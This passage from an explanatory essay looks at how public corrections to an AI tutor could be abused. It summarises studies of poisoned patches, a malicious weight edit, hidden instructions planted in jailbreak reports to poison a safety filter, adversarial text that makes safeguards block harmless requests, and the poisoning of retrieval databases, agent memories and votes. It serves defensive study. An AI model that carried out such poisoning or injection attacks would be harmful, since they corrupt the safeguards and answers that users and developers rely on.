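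Some reviews praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse. On these, patches specifying which of the two the model should go by raised the share of answers that followed the instruction from 52% to 80%. Where a patch didn't apply, 99.4% of answers stayed the same. On ordinary test sets of reviews, a handful of patches improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, but they took little work. In two of three comparisons, the developer would have needed about 100 labelled examples to get the same gain from further training.

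Murty and colleagues also tried cruder, over-broad fixes. One replaced the word "bomb" with "good" wherever it appeared, and treated other slang the same way. It worked nearly as well as patches on reviews that used slang. But on 67 sentences that used the words in their usual sense, such as one about police finding a bomb in a restaurant, accuracy fell from 100% to 88%. Pasting the patches into the model's input without a gate lowered it to 70%. Current models follow written instructions much better than this one did, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes.

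Even correct patches could do harm. In another test, the model had to decide whether a text implied that two people were married. Murty and colleagues measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Training the model to accept patches lowered the score from 65.5 to 61.4, and adding seven patches raised it to 72.9. But four of the seven lowered the score when each was added on its own. The worst, which brought it down to 49.4, stated that someone's daughter is not their spouse. That is true, but the gate also applied the patch to texts it didn't fit. With all seven patches available, a better-fitting one usually took its place. A reviewer who tested each patch separately would have rejected four of the seven, even though the full set improved the score.

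The choice between patches depends only on how well each condition fits the problem, not on whether the advice is right. A hostile corrector could therefore override a sound general rule about fractions by writing a false rule about fractions of a pizza, which would be chosen for pizza problems because it fits them better. Murty and colleagues wrote all their patches themselves, so they didn't test this.

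In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) stored users' corrections in a memory. A language model wrote step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, and people commented on the mistakes, for example "Get in a car before driving". The system saved each comment with the faulty plan. When a new plan closely resembled a saved one, the system fetched the comment, and a second model turned it into a specific change.

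The second model made exactly the expected change 38% of the time when it had a comment written for that plan, and 3.5% of the time with no comment. It got 12 of 72 right instead of 5 when it had comments recalled from similar plans. These figures understate its success, because it sometimes made a good change in different words.

When Tandon and colleagues supplied irrelevant comments, the score fell to 3%, about the same as without feedback. The score counts only correct changes, so it doesn't measure whether a wrong change left the plan as bad as before or made it worse. Tandon and colleagues warn that hostile or mistaken feedback could pollute the memory, but they didn't test feedback designed to do damage.

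They also found that when people phrased the same correction differently, the model made an identical change only about 60% of the time. Many of the differences were trivial, but a reviewer who reads only the comment can't be sure what change it will cause, so the tutor's reviewers would also need to see the resulting hints.

### Editing the weights

A third kind of fix changes a fact inside the model. The developer calculates a small adjustment to the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question and its paraphrases, while its other answers stay the same. No written condition determines where the edit applies, so how far it spreads depends on what else those weights do.

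A malicious edit takes full effect after a single submission, as a rule does, but like a vote, it leaves no readable entry in the model. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing a copy of GPT-J, an openly available language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The copy's score on a standard test barely changed.

Mithril had access to the model's weights, which the tutor's visitors would not have. But a developer could offer a "correct this fact" form and turn accepted entries into edits. The main protection would then be the rule for accepting entries. The developer could reverse the latest edit by subtracting the same adjustment from the weights. Reversing an older edit is less certain to work, because the developer calculated every later adjustment for a model that already contained that edit.

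### Making safety filters block ordinary requests

Attackers found ways to exploit automatic repair systems long before chatbots existed. In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) could spread too fast for specialists to write filters by hand. Researchers therefore built systems that collected suspicious network traffic, looked for text strings shared by many messages, and issued these strings as "signatures" for filters to block.

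An attacker could send traffic that looked like a worm but contained text from ordinary requests, such as part of the address of a popular web page. The signature generator would issue that text, and the filter would block people trying to visit the page. Chung and Mok called this an "allergy attack" in 2006, because the defence harms what it is supposed to protect. One remedy was to test each signature against an archive of normal traffic before using it, but an archive can't contain requests for pages that don't exist yet.

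A signature is a rule that forbids something, and anyone who could send traffic to such a system could in effect submit one. Of all the attacks here, this is the closest in form to a malicious public ban, although the attacker had to trick the software into writing the rule.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a modern equivalent called Rapid Response, which Anthropic uses as part of its safeguards. When someone finds a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get round a model's safety rules, a language model writes variations on it. The developer then trains a safety filter to recognise them. In the attack, the submitted jailbreaks contained hidden instructions that made the language model write harmless questions instead, and these entered the training data marked as unsafe.

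Eighteen such reports supplied about 1% of the filter's 6,000 training examples. Depending on the attacker's target, the filter then blocked:

- 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions;
- 98% of harmless questions about professional law, and 47% of those about high-school biology;
- 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those that mentioned its competitor Claude.

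Without poisoning, the filter blocked almost none of the multiple-choice or subject questions. Across five attacks on particular subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of questions on the target subject and about 5% of questions on others. Huang and colleagues note that a narrow attack is less likely to attract the developer's attention. A publisher could use one to stop the tutor from discussing a rival's workbook.

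These attackers could only add examples of unsafe requests and could not change the safe ones. A reporting tool that accepts only complaints gives the public the same kind of influence. The attack probably worked with so few reports because the safe training examples included little about the chosen subjects to contradict the poison. A large stock of approved hints on every topic should make the attack harder to carry out on the tutor, though the experiment didn't vary how well the safe examples covered the chosen subjects.

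Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, a language model that inspected each report, missed about 10% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 reports to get 18 through, which would not be hard if reports were free and anonymous. The second defence used a variation-writing model that its developers had trained to ignore hidden instructions. In the test on professional law, it reduced wrongful blocking from 98% to zero. However, the attackers had used fixed, hand-written instructions, and Huang and colleagues expect adaptive ones to work better.

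Attackers can also trigger a filter's mistakes without retraining it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, added a short text to harmless requests to make safeguards reject them. Their targets included Meta's Llama Guard safety filters and chatbots that refuse requests themselves. The results depended heavily on the attacker's access.

| What the attacker could do | Safeguard | Harmless requests rejected |
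|---|---|---|
| Add text to requests, knowing the filter's weights | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Add text to requests, after testing it on the safeguard | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Add text to requests, after testing it on the safeguard | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| Add text to requests, after testing it on the safeguard | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| Supply 10 training examples | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| Supply 10 training examples | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
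| Supply 20 training examples and add a trigger to requests | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| Supply 20 training examples and add a trigger to requests | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

Newer safeguards were not always more robust. Although GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded more often against Llama Guard 3 than against the first Llama Guard. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but with them the filters caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking.

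Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker adds the text by exploiting a software flaw or persuading someone to install a doctored request template, which harms the people who use that template. If the tutor copied public rules into the instructions that accompany every request, a corrector could reach every child without breaking into anything. Some of the effective text was only about 30 characters long and looked like nonsense, so a human reviewer would probably question it. But the triggers that worked with poisoned training examples could be ordinary sentences.

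Attackers can also make a safety check unavailable. In *From Shield to Target* by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), text planted in documents made the checking model reason for so long that it slowed AI agents by a factor of up to 148.

### Standing instructions and fetched texts

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) studied changes to the system prompt, which affect everyone who later uses the system. They assumed the attacker breaks into the software or distributes a doctored application. If the tutor's developer put a public rule in the system prompt, that rule would also affect every later user.

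Plain instructions worked on every model and task that Guo and Cai tested. For instance, after someone added a line asserting that a piece of code had no vulnerabilities, the models stopped reporting flaws they had found before. Guo and Cai graded each attack as highly effective, partly effective or not effective, and did not report success rates. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

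One of their attacks shows what a careless corrector could do to a maths tutor. It adds worked examples that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would approve them all. For example, one might say that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. That works for those two numbers, but the same reasoning makes 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Many children have this misconception, and a parent who writes a hint might have it too. Ordinary language models that had seen such examples typically made the same mistake on new problems. Large models trained to reason were only partly misled, and a smaller reasoning model was affected least, apparently because it often failed to follow the faulty reasoning.

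Asking the model to think step by step did not prevent the error. It went away only when the user spelled out the correct steps, which a child asking for help can't do.

A system with too many corrections to fit in its prompt can store them in a database and fetch the few that seem most relevant to each question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how many false texts an attacker would have to add to such a database, using three collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts each from Wikipedia and the web. The attacker could not read the database or query the model, but could choose a question in advance and plant five texts for it.

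With the language model PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's false answer to between 91% and 99% of the chosen questions, depending on the collection. The five planted texts made up about 0.0002% of the smallest collection. Adding more honest texts on other subjects would not have helped, because the system used only five texts to answer each question, and usually nearly all of them were planted.

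To succeed, a planted text has to resemble the question closely enough for the software to fetch it, and it has to state the false answer convincingly. In the smallest collection, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with texts that only repeated the question, 69% with texts that only told the false story, and 97% with texts that did both. Zou and colleagues found that rewording the questions and screening for unnatural language were not enough to stop the attack.

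These were questions with short factual answers, and the models are several years old. A newer model might notice when a planted text contradicts what it knows. It would be less likely to notice a false version of a local rule, such as how a particular school wants pupils to set out long division. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that do security work and found that false write-ups were most effective when the agents had difficulty checking their claims. A single write-up could affect every agent that fetched it, especially when little other evidence was available.

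The planted text need not contain a false fact. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) examines documents that change which rule a model applies to correct facts. In its setting, the attacker can't alter the application's fixed list of sources allowed to supply rules. If a tutor accepts corrections from the public, the public is already on its list.

### Memories that build up during use

AI agents increasingly keep notes from one task to the next. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe four ways an agent may store something harmful in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The agent may obey an instruction to remember the information, decide that it is worth keeping, include it when summarising a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Current agents usually store the result without further checks.

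Across two agents, attacks that planted false entries in these ways succeeded about half the time on average. The agents that saved and consulted their notes more readily were easier to attack. Defences that look for malicious instructions missed some attacks, because a false note can look like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker can't act as a user and has to hide the material in web pages, emails or other content the agent reads. A public corrector has an easier task, because the tutor invites submissions.

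*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks on the current conversation, on stored memories and on reusable skills, which are stored procedures, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. Dash and colleagues explain that errors can become entrenched because some agents revise their own procedures and treat every step that ran without a technical fault as confirmed. A procedure that wrongly adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators always runs without a technical fault, so such an agent would keep it and build on it.

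Dash and colleagues left out memories that several users share, which are the closest match to public corrections. In *MURMUR* by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), one member of a group sends ordinary-looking messages that enter the shared memory and later cause the agent to act wrongly for someone else. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that in a shared workplace assistant, a message from any member, or from anyone who takes over a member's account, can affect the answers colleagues receive. Unlike the tutor, a workplace at least knows who its members are.

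Careless people can cause the same problem. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which something one honest user stored affects another user's task. A teacher might tell the tutor to give full solutions, meaning only for a revision class. The instruction would be right for that class, but if the tutor saved it as a general preference, children elsewhere would get full solutions to their homework.

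*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would defeat it. But removing duplicates doesn't help against five differently worded texts of the kind Zou and colleagues used.

### Finding and deleting a bad rule

A faulty rule is easier to deal with than a faulty vote, because a person can read the rule and the developer can delete it without retraining the model. Murty and colleagues list easy removal among the benefits of patches. These advantages depend on someone noticing the problem and on the rule remaining a separate entry.

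Reviewers can look for some bad rules before they take effect. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies how ordinary conversations can gradually corrupt an agent's stored instructions, and it tested a tool that audits every change before the agent saves it. The paper also scores changes by comparing the added lines with a list of warning signs. Removing a requirement to ask for confirmation is rated most severe, and making confirmation optional or exempting routine tasks is rated lower. For the tutor, a similar check could flag any permitting rule that weakens an existing ban. It would be less useful against unnecessary bans, because they read like extra caution.

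To catch those, the developer could keep a list of cases where a hint is known to be good and check that no new ban blocks any of them. In Riddle Books, each hint came with one diagram that it suited, out of about 540. If a malicious ban blocked a hint for 54 of these diagrams, chosen without regard to the list, it would have only a 10% chance of blocking the known good case and being caught. With ten known good cases per hint, that chance rises to about 65%. But an attacker who has seen the list could write a ban that avoids every case on it.

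Large collections of rules are harder to check because the rules interact. If an attacker submits three overlapping bans on the same hint, a developer cannot find the cause by switching off one rule at a time and seeing whether the problem disappears. The other two bans still block the hint, so each ban looks harmless. Testing every pair among 5,000 rules would take about 12.5 million tests and would still miss a set of three.

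For rules like those in Riddle Books, the developer can avoid this by starting from the blocked hint. Because the rules' conditions are precise, the software can quickly check all 5,000 rules against one situation and list every rule that blocks the hint. This doesn't work for rules that are together in a system prompt, since the model doesn't record which of them influenced its answer.

Conditions written in ordinary language bring another problem, because a model has to judge whether each one applies. Suppose it wrongly applies each ban in one case out of 1,000, independently of the others. With 5,000 bans, at least one would misfire in more than 99% of situations, even if every ban was sensible. The patching system of Murty and colleagues avoids this accumulation by using only the best-fitting patch, but another patch can then displace a ban, so the ban is no longer a hard constraint.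 It can also be hard to tell which rule is responsible for an answer in their system. In the marriage test, when the patches changed the model's answer, the chosen patch's condition held only 43% of the time.

The developer could make the conditions more precise, but would then usually need more of them. *GAVEL* (2026) reports this trade-off in a system that monitors a model's internal activity and applies readable safety rules to what it detects. The rules become unwieldy if the concepts they are built from are too narrow, such as a separate concept for each variety of hate speech.

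Memory systems can lose the advantage of easy deletion altogether. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, describes the memory after session *t* as

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ),

where *τ*ₜ is the record of what happened in that session and *U* stands for whatever the software does to extract, merge or summarise it. Each version of the memory builds on the one before. If a bad correction arrives in session 10 and the developer discovers it after session 500, its effects may have passed through 490 updates. Deleting the original entry would leave any summaries that include it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a summary can look harmless and still steer what the model later writes, so reading through the memory may not reveal the problem.

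The developer can prevent much of this by keeping every submission in its original form and treating summaries as temporary. After finding a bad correction, the developer would delete it and regenerate the summaries, which takes more work than deleting a line but usually much less than retraining a model. If the developer has also recorded which account sent each submission, they can use one confirmed bad rule to find everything else that account submitted, although an attacker who expects this will use a new account for every rule.

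## Tests of filtering contributors by their track record

A record of who submitted what is also useful before anyone has found a bad fix, because people who submit one bad correction often submit others. A developer can score each person on their past submissions and use the score to decide whether to trust their next one. Nearly all the evidence concerns labels and votes, which people submit in large numbers. No published test appears to have scored people who write binding rules.

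### How a score works

The developer needs something to compare a person's submissions with. Gold questions would work, but Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that a company can't plant them in conversations that users start. In the SafetyMix tests, Ju and colleagues instead compared each person with the rest of the crowd. They split the labelled messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for every part so that they could compare each label with a prediction it had not influenced.

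The simplest filter removes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Another removes all labels from users whose labels disagree too often. A combined filter removes all labels from the worst users and then the suspect labels from everyone else. The last filter gives each label a trust score that depends partly on the same user's other labels.

The trust score is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a user of the tutor has judged five hints. Let *y* be 1 if the user marked a hint unsuitable and 0 if they marked it suitable, and let *p* be the classifier's probability that it is unsuitable. The agreement between them is

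*f* = *y* *p* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*).

| Hint | User's label | Classifier's probability of "unsuitable" | Agreement *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsuitable | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Suitable | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Unsuitable | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Suitable | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Suitable | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The trust score of a label is α*f* + (1 − α)*g*, where *f* is the label's own agreement, *g* is the average agreement of the user's other labels, and α sets the weight on *f*. For hint 5, *f* is 0.60 and *g* is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.25)/4 = 0.175. With α at one half, the score is 0.30 + 0.0875, or about 0.39. A developer who discards every label scoring below 0.5 would discard this one, although its own agreement is above that cutoff.

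The same calculation can protect an honest expert. Suppose a teacher whose other labels average 0.875 marks a hint correctly, but the classifier misjudges it and *f* is only 0.30. A filter based on this label alone would remove it, but the label's trust score is about 0.59, so the developer keeps it.

### What the filters achieved

Each SafetyMix experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half of the users were trolls. The standard trolls flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues measured the final classifier's error on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels, weighting the two kinds equally. The table shows error rates for some of the user types.

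| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls who flip labels | Careless users | Trolls who mark everything unsafe | Trolls who mark hard unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 21% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 21% | 30% |
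| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Against the standard trolls, the combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12%. Even perfect removal would have left an error of 8%, because it reduces the amount of training data. Removing whole users on its own was less effective, probably because it also removed the trolls' correct labels.

Track records made no difference against careless users, since removing suspect labels one by one worked just as well as the combined filter. They mattered much more against trolls who marked everything unsafe, because only the combined filter helped much against them. These trolls resemble correctors who try to ban every hint.

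The filter also discarded a lot of good work. Against the standard trolls, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but these made up only 54% of what it removed. A developer with millions of votes can tolerate that loss, but a tutor that receives a few hundred fixes a month would lose many good corrections.

### Trolls who submit only hard cases

Every filter that compared labels with the crowd's increased the error against the "gaslight" trolls, who marked hard unsafe messages as safe. The error rose from 21% with no filter to 28% with the combined filter. A classifier with no false alarms would have a 28% error if it missed 56% of the unsafe messages.

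The comparison fails because nobody in the crowd had labelled veiled insults correctly. The honest users submitted ordinary messages. If about 10% of these were unsafe, as in the collection they came from, the training data held roughly 10 messages correctly marked unsafe and 100 veiled insults marked safe. A classifier trained on this data would learn to treat veiled insults as safe. If it gave a new one a 10% chance of being unsafe, a troll who marked it safe would get an agreement of 0.90, while an honest user who marked it unsafe would get 0.10.

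The combined filter still removed 63% of the trolls' messages. But about a third of the messages it removed were honest, and losing even a few of the 10 or so correct "unsafe" labels would leave the classifier with little to learn from. The loss of honest messages can't fully explain the error, because the filter that removed suspect users caught the same share of the trolls' messages without removing any honest ones, and the error with that filter was 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lack of correctly labelled hard messages and the lopsided labels are part of the problem, and they found no solution.

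An attacker could do the same to the tutor by choosing rare ratio problems that no teacher has reviewed and marking a misleading hint as suitable for all of them. Recruiting more honest users wouldn't help unless some of them looked at those problems. The company would do better to pay teachers to label a few problems of each neglected kind.

### Votes from a deployed chatbot

SafetyMix used real messages but simulated users. Ju and colleagues therefore also tested their methods on conversations with BlenderBot 3, where crowdworkers had judged 31% of the human messages to be poor quality. Crowdworkers labelled a further 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers tried to find the bad ones with an existing safety classifier. Detection improved when they averaged each message's score with the scores of the same user's other messages. However, they tested detection of bad messages,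 not dishonest feedback.

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, planned to filter the public's data by user before training on it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, reported the result. They trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from the public, and its predictions matched crowdworkers' unanimous judgements 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose votes disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised its accuracy to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public votes raised this to 89.2%.

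The filter therefore helped much less with real votes than in the simulation, probably in part because real trolls cast fewer dishonest votes than simulated ones. The researchers classed about 30% of the conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in them. Yet many people who were rude to the chatbot still voted honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Discarding the votes of everyone who swore at the chatbot would lose a lot of useful feedback.

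Thumbs-down votes were less reliable for everyone. Crowdworkers gave a good rating to 53% of the replies that users had marked nonsensical and 46% of those they had marked inappropriate. Some of these mismatches may be honest disagreement, which a track record based on agreement with the crowd can't distinguish from carelessness.

### Learning from consistent liars

A troll who reliably gives the wrong answer also reveals the right one, so a system can use trolls' answers instead of removing them. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tested this with 200 messages and 50 simulated users. Five users rated each message, and latent class analysis, a statistical method, sorted the messages into two groups while estimating how often each user applied each label to each group.

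Suppose a troll flips 95% of their labels. They are 19 times as likely to mark a message safe if it is unsafe as if it is safe, so the developer can reverse their labels. Someone who instead picks a label at random 95% of the time is right 52.5% of the time, and is only about 1.1 times as likely to mark a message safe if it is safe as if it is unsafe.

This matched Ilagan's findings. The method recovered the right labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. When 90% of users instead labelled mostly at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to compare it directly with the filters of Ju and colleagues.

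The method finds two groups but doesn't identify which is safe. Ilagan assumes that the larger one is, because a decent chatbot produces safe replies more than half the time. In the tutor's table, where only 20,000 of the 54,000 pairs were harmless, the same assumption would reverse every answer. Teachers could judge a few dozen pairs to show which group is safe. If attackers can choose what people label, they could also make the assumption false by flooding the system with unsafe examples.

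It also needs several ratings of each item, at least twice as many items as users, and users who have applied both labels. The last condition excludes anyone who marks everything safe. Most importantly, it requires that trolls lie about everything. The publisher who wants to advertise a workbook would lie only about hints that mention the workbook, and would otherwise look like an honest user.

### Building up a good record and then using it

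A good record also makes a user's bad submissions more likely to be accepted. In the trust-score calculation, a false label with an agreement of 0.10 would normally fail the cut-off of 0.5. But if the user's other labels average 0.95, the false label scores 0.525 and passes. Under a rule that removes users when more than 30% of their labels look wrong, someone with 100 good labels could add 42 bad ones without being removed, though one would be enough if the tutor had to follow every accepted fix.

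Systems that give reliable people extra weight face a worse version of this problem. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied one such method, which repeatedly averages people's answers and then recalculates each person's weight as

*w* = log(*D*/*d*),

where *d* is the total distance between that person's answers and the averages, and *D* is the sum of these distances over everyone. If *D* is 1,000, an honest but imprecise person with a *d* of 50 has a weight of about 3.0, while an attacker who copies the consensus closely enough to reach 5 has a weight of about 5.3. The attacker can then use the extra weight on a chosen item. Fang and colleagues found that attackers who made up 10% of workers could substantially increase the errors on one dataset. Dividing people into groups, averaging within each group and taking the median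 of the averages reduced the damage, as did removing people with unusual influence.

Attackers on Chatbot Arena may need to do little honest voting to evade detection. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a detector for voters who behave unlike normal users. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal, the detector's accuracy fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a similar detector could catch attackers who voted at random on models they didn't care about, but failed when they copied the public ranking instead.

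*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests another test, which is to check for voters whose choices always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects. A tutoring company could likewise look for accounts whose fixes all benefit one publisher. The paper warns that this pattern is hard to detect if attackers spread the votes over a group of voters or manipulate only some of their votes.

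Scores that people give each other also tend to be too high. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) note in *Boomerang* that most workers and employers on paid crowd platforms have high ratings, despite much poor work and many unfair rejections, because people feel social pressure not to give bad ratings.

One remedy for overly generous ratings is to make them work against the person who gives them. If an employer rates a worker highly, that worker gets the earliest access to the employer's next tasks. Workers see tasks from the employers they rated highly at the top of their list. In field experiments, both sides gave ratings closer to their private opinions. The tutor could similarly send reviewers more submissions from the correctors they had praised. That would discourage reviewers from giving praise out of politeness, but it wouldn't deter a reviewer who was working with the attacker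 and wanted to receive the attacker's submissions.

### Newcomers, and tests on recent language models

A new account has no track record, and most parents who correct a tutor may do so only once. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of 227 people who had compared chatbot replies. The average score was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the scores below 0.4 belonged to people who had labelled very few examples, so a low score often meant that there was little data about that person.

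Cai and Li's approach gives an idea of how many votes a record needs. They have a stronger and a weaker model answer the same question, and check how often each user prefers the stronger one's reply. If *μ* is the share of people who would prefer the stronger model's reply on careful reading, and *η* is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, that user picks it with probability

1/2 + *η*(*μ* − 1/2).

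With *μ* at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the option the test counts as correct 74% of the time, and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. If the developer accepted anyone who picked it at least 7 times out of 10, about 17% of random clickers would pass and 25% of attentive users would fail. With 50 votes and a pass mark of 32, about 3% of random clickers would pass and 4% of attentive users would fail.

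Cai and Li tested the method by simulating 400 users with 50 votes each and training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the votes of the 80% who seemed most attentive. With *μ* at 0.74, testers' simulated preferences favoured the model trained on the filtered votes over the original model 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on every vote. Filtering gave no improvement when the two answering models were equally good, because attentive and careless users both split their votes evenly.

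Huang and colleagues used real annotators and models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They jointly estimated each annotator's typical errors and the most likely correct answers, then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On one test of difficult questions, adding this method to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also excluded 29% of the comparisons in one dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

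Neither experiment included deliberate attackers. Cai and Li's formula doesn't account for someone who deliberately prefers bad replies, and an attacker could earn a high attentiveness score by voting carefully on ordinary questions. Filters that don't use information about the contributor may do no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to extract proprietary data, with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. Most of the filters it tested caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

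Even a filter that correctly identifies inconsistent people can change what the system learns about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. If parents from one community answer less consistently because the questions are unclear to them, a reliability filter could remove their views along with the noise.

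The company behind a tutor with binding rules could limit what newcomers can do, much as Community Notes makes new members rate notes before writing them. Or it could assess the rule instead of its author. A rule that covers all 540 situations for one hint amounts to 540 labels, and software could compare each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on teachers' judgements. This would expose a rule that bans obviously good hints, even if a new account wrote it, but it would have the same weakness on hard cases that teachers had not reviewed.

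### Proof that each account is a different person

These scores all lose their value if a person with a bad record can open another account. A personhood credential is meant to prevent this without revealing who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines it as a digital certificate stating that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not received one from that issuer before. The issuer therefore serves as the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) explains that people can use cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs to show that they hold a credential without disclosing personal information.

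A credential that limits each person to one account could block many more bad fixes. In the earlier panel calculation, where 10% of people were hostile, 500 of 1,000 bad fixes got through when each hostile person had nine accounts, but only 9 got through when each had one. A credential could also make bans last if it gave the tutor the same pseudonym for a person on every visit. But a site that accepts credentials from four issuers may allow each person four accounts, and people could still lend or sell their credentials.

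The best-known scheme, World, usually relies on an iris scan by a device called an Orb. In October 2026, people could download its app widely but still had to visit an Orb for its "Proof of Human" (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes plans to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World is also moving into banking and verifying AI agents. If a verified person can send an agent, a credential doesn't show that a human read the hint.

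A credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest or careful. The calculation that gives each person one account still assumes that 10% of people are hostile, and a credential doesn't stop the gaslight strategy or the patient attacker. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* similarly concludes that requiring voters to log in makes an attack much more expensive but can't rule it out.

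Requiring an iris scan would also keep out some honest people. Many parents would not have their irises scanned to report one bad hint, and the children who see most of the tutor's mistakes should not have to. People far from an Orb couldn't take part. A company could let anyone report a problem anonymously and require a credential only from those who propose or review binding rules. It would lose some good rule-writers but would still hear about the harms that only users notice.

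## Evidence from Community Notes on requiring agreement between opposed groups

A credential can show that ten accounts belong to ten people, but all ten may be colleagues who want the tutor to recommend the same workbook. A bridging algorithm is meant to reduce this problem by giving the most weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other, since they are less likely to share a bias or a plan. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system that X has run worldwide since 2022.

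In Community Notes, volunteers on X write short notes to correct misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. The tutor would work in much the same way if strangers proposed fixes and software decided which took effect. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after a delay, the ratings, so researchers can rerun the algorithm's decisions and simulate attacks. But a note only adds text below one post, which stays visible, whereas an accepted rule changes what the tutor does wherever the rule applies.

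### How the score discounts one-sided support

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how much more generous this user is than other raters.
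- *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness, after allowing for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ is the effect of viewpoint. Every user and every note has a position on a line, with zero in the middle. The product raises the expected rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm estimates the positions from who agreed with whom in the past, without anyone entering users' politics. On X, the positions run roughly from left to right. To appear publicly, a note must have an *i*ₙ of at least about 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other checks.

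The algorithm penalises large values when it fits the model, and penalises *i*ₙ five times as heavily as the positions. If viewpoint can explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore attributes most of that support to viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on *i*ₙ has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness.

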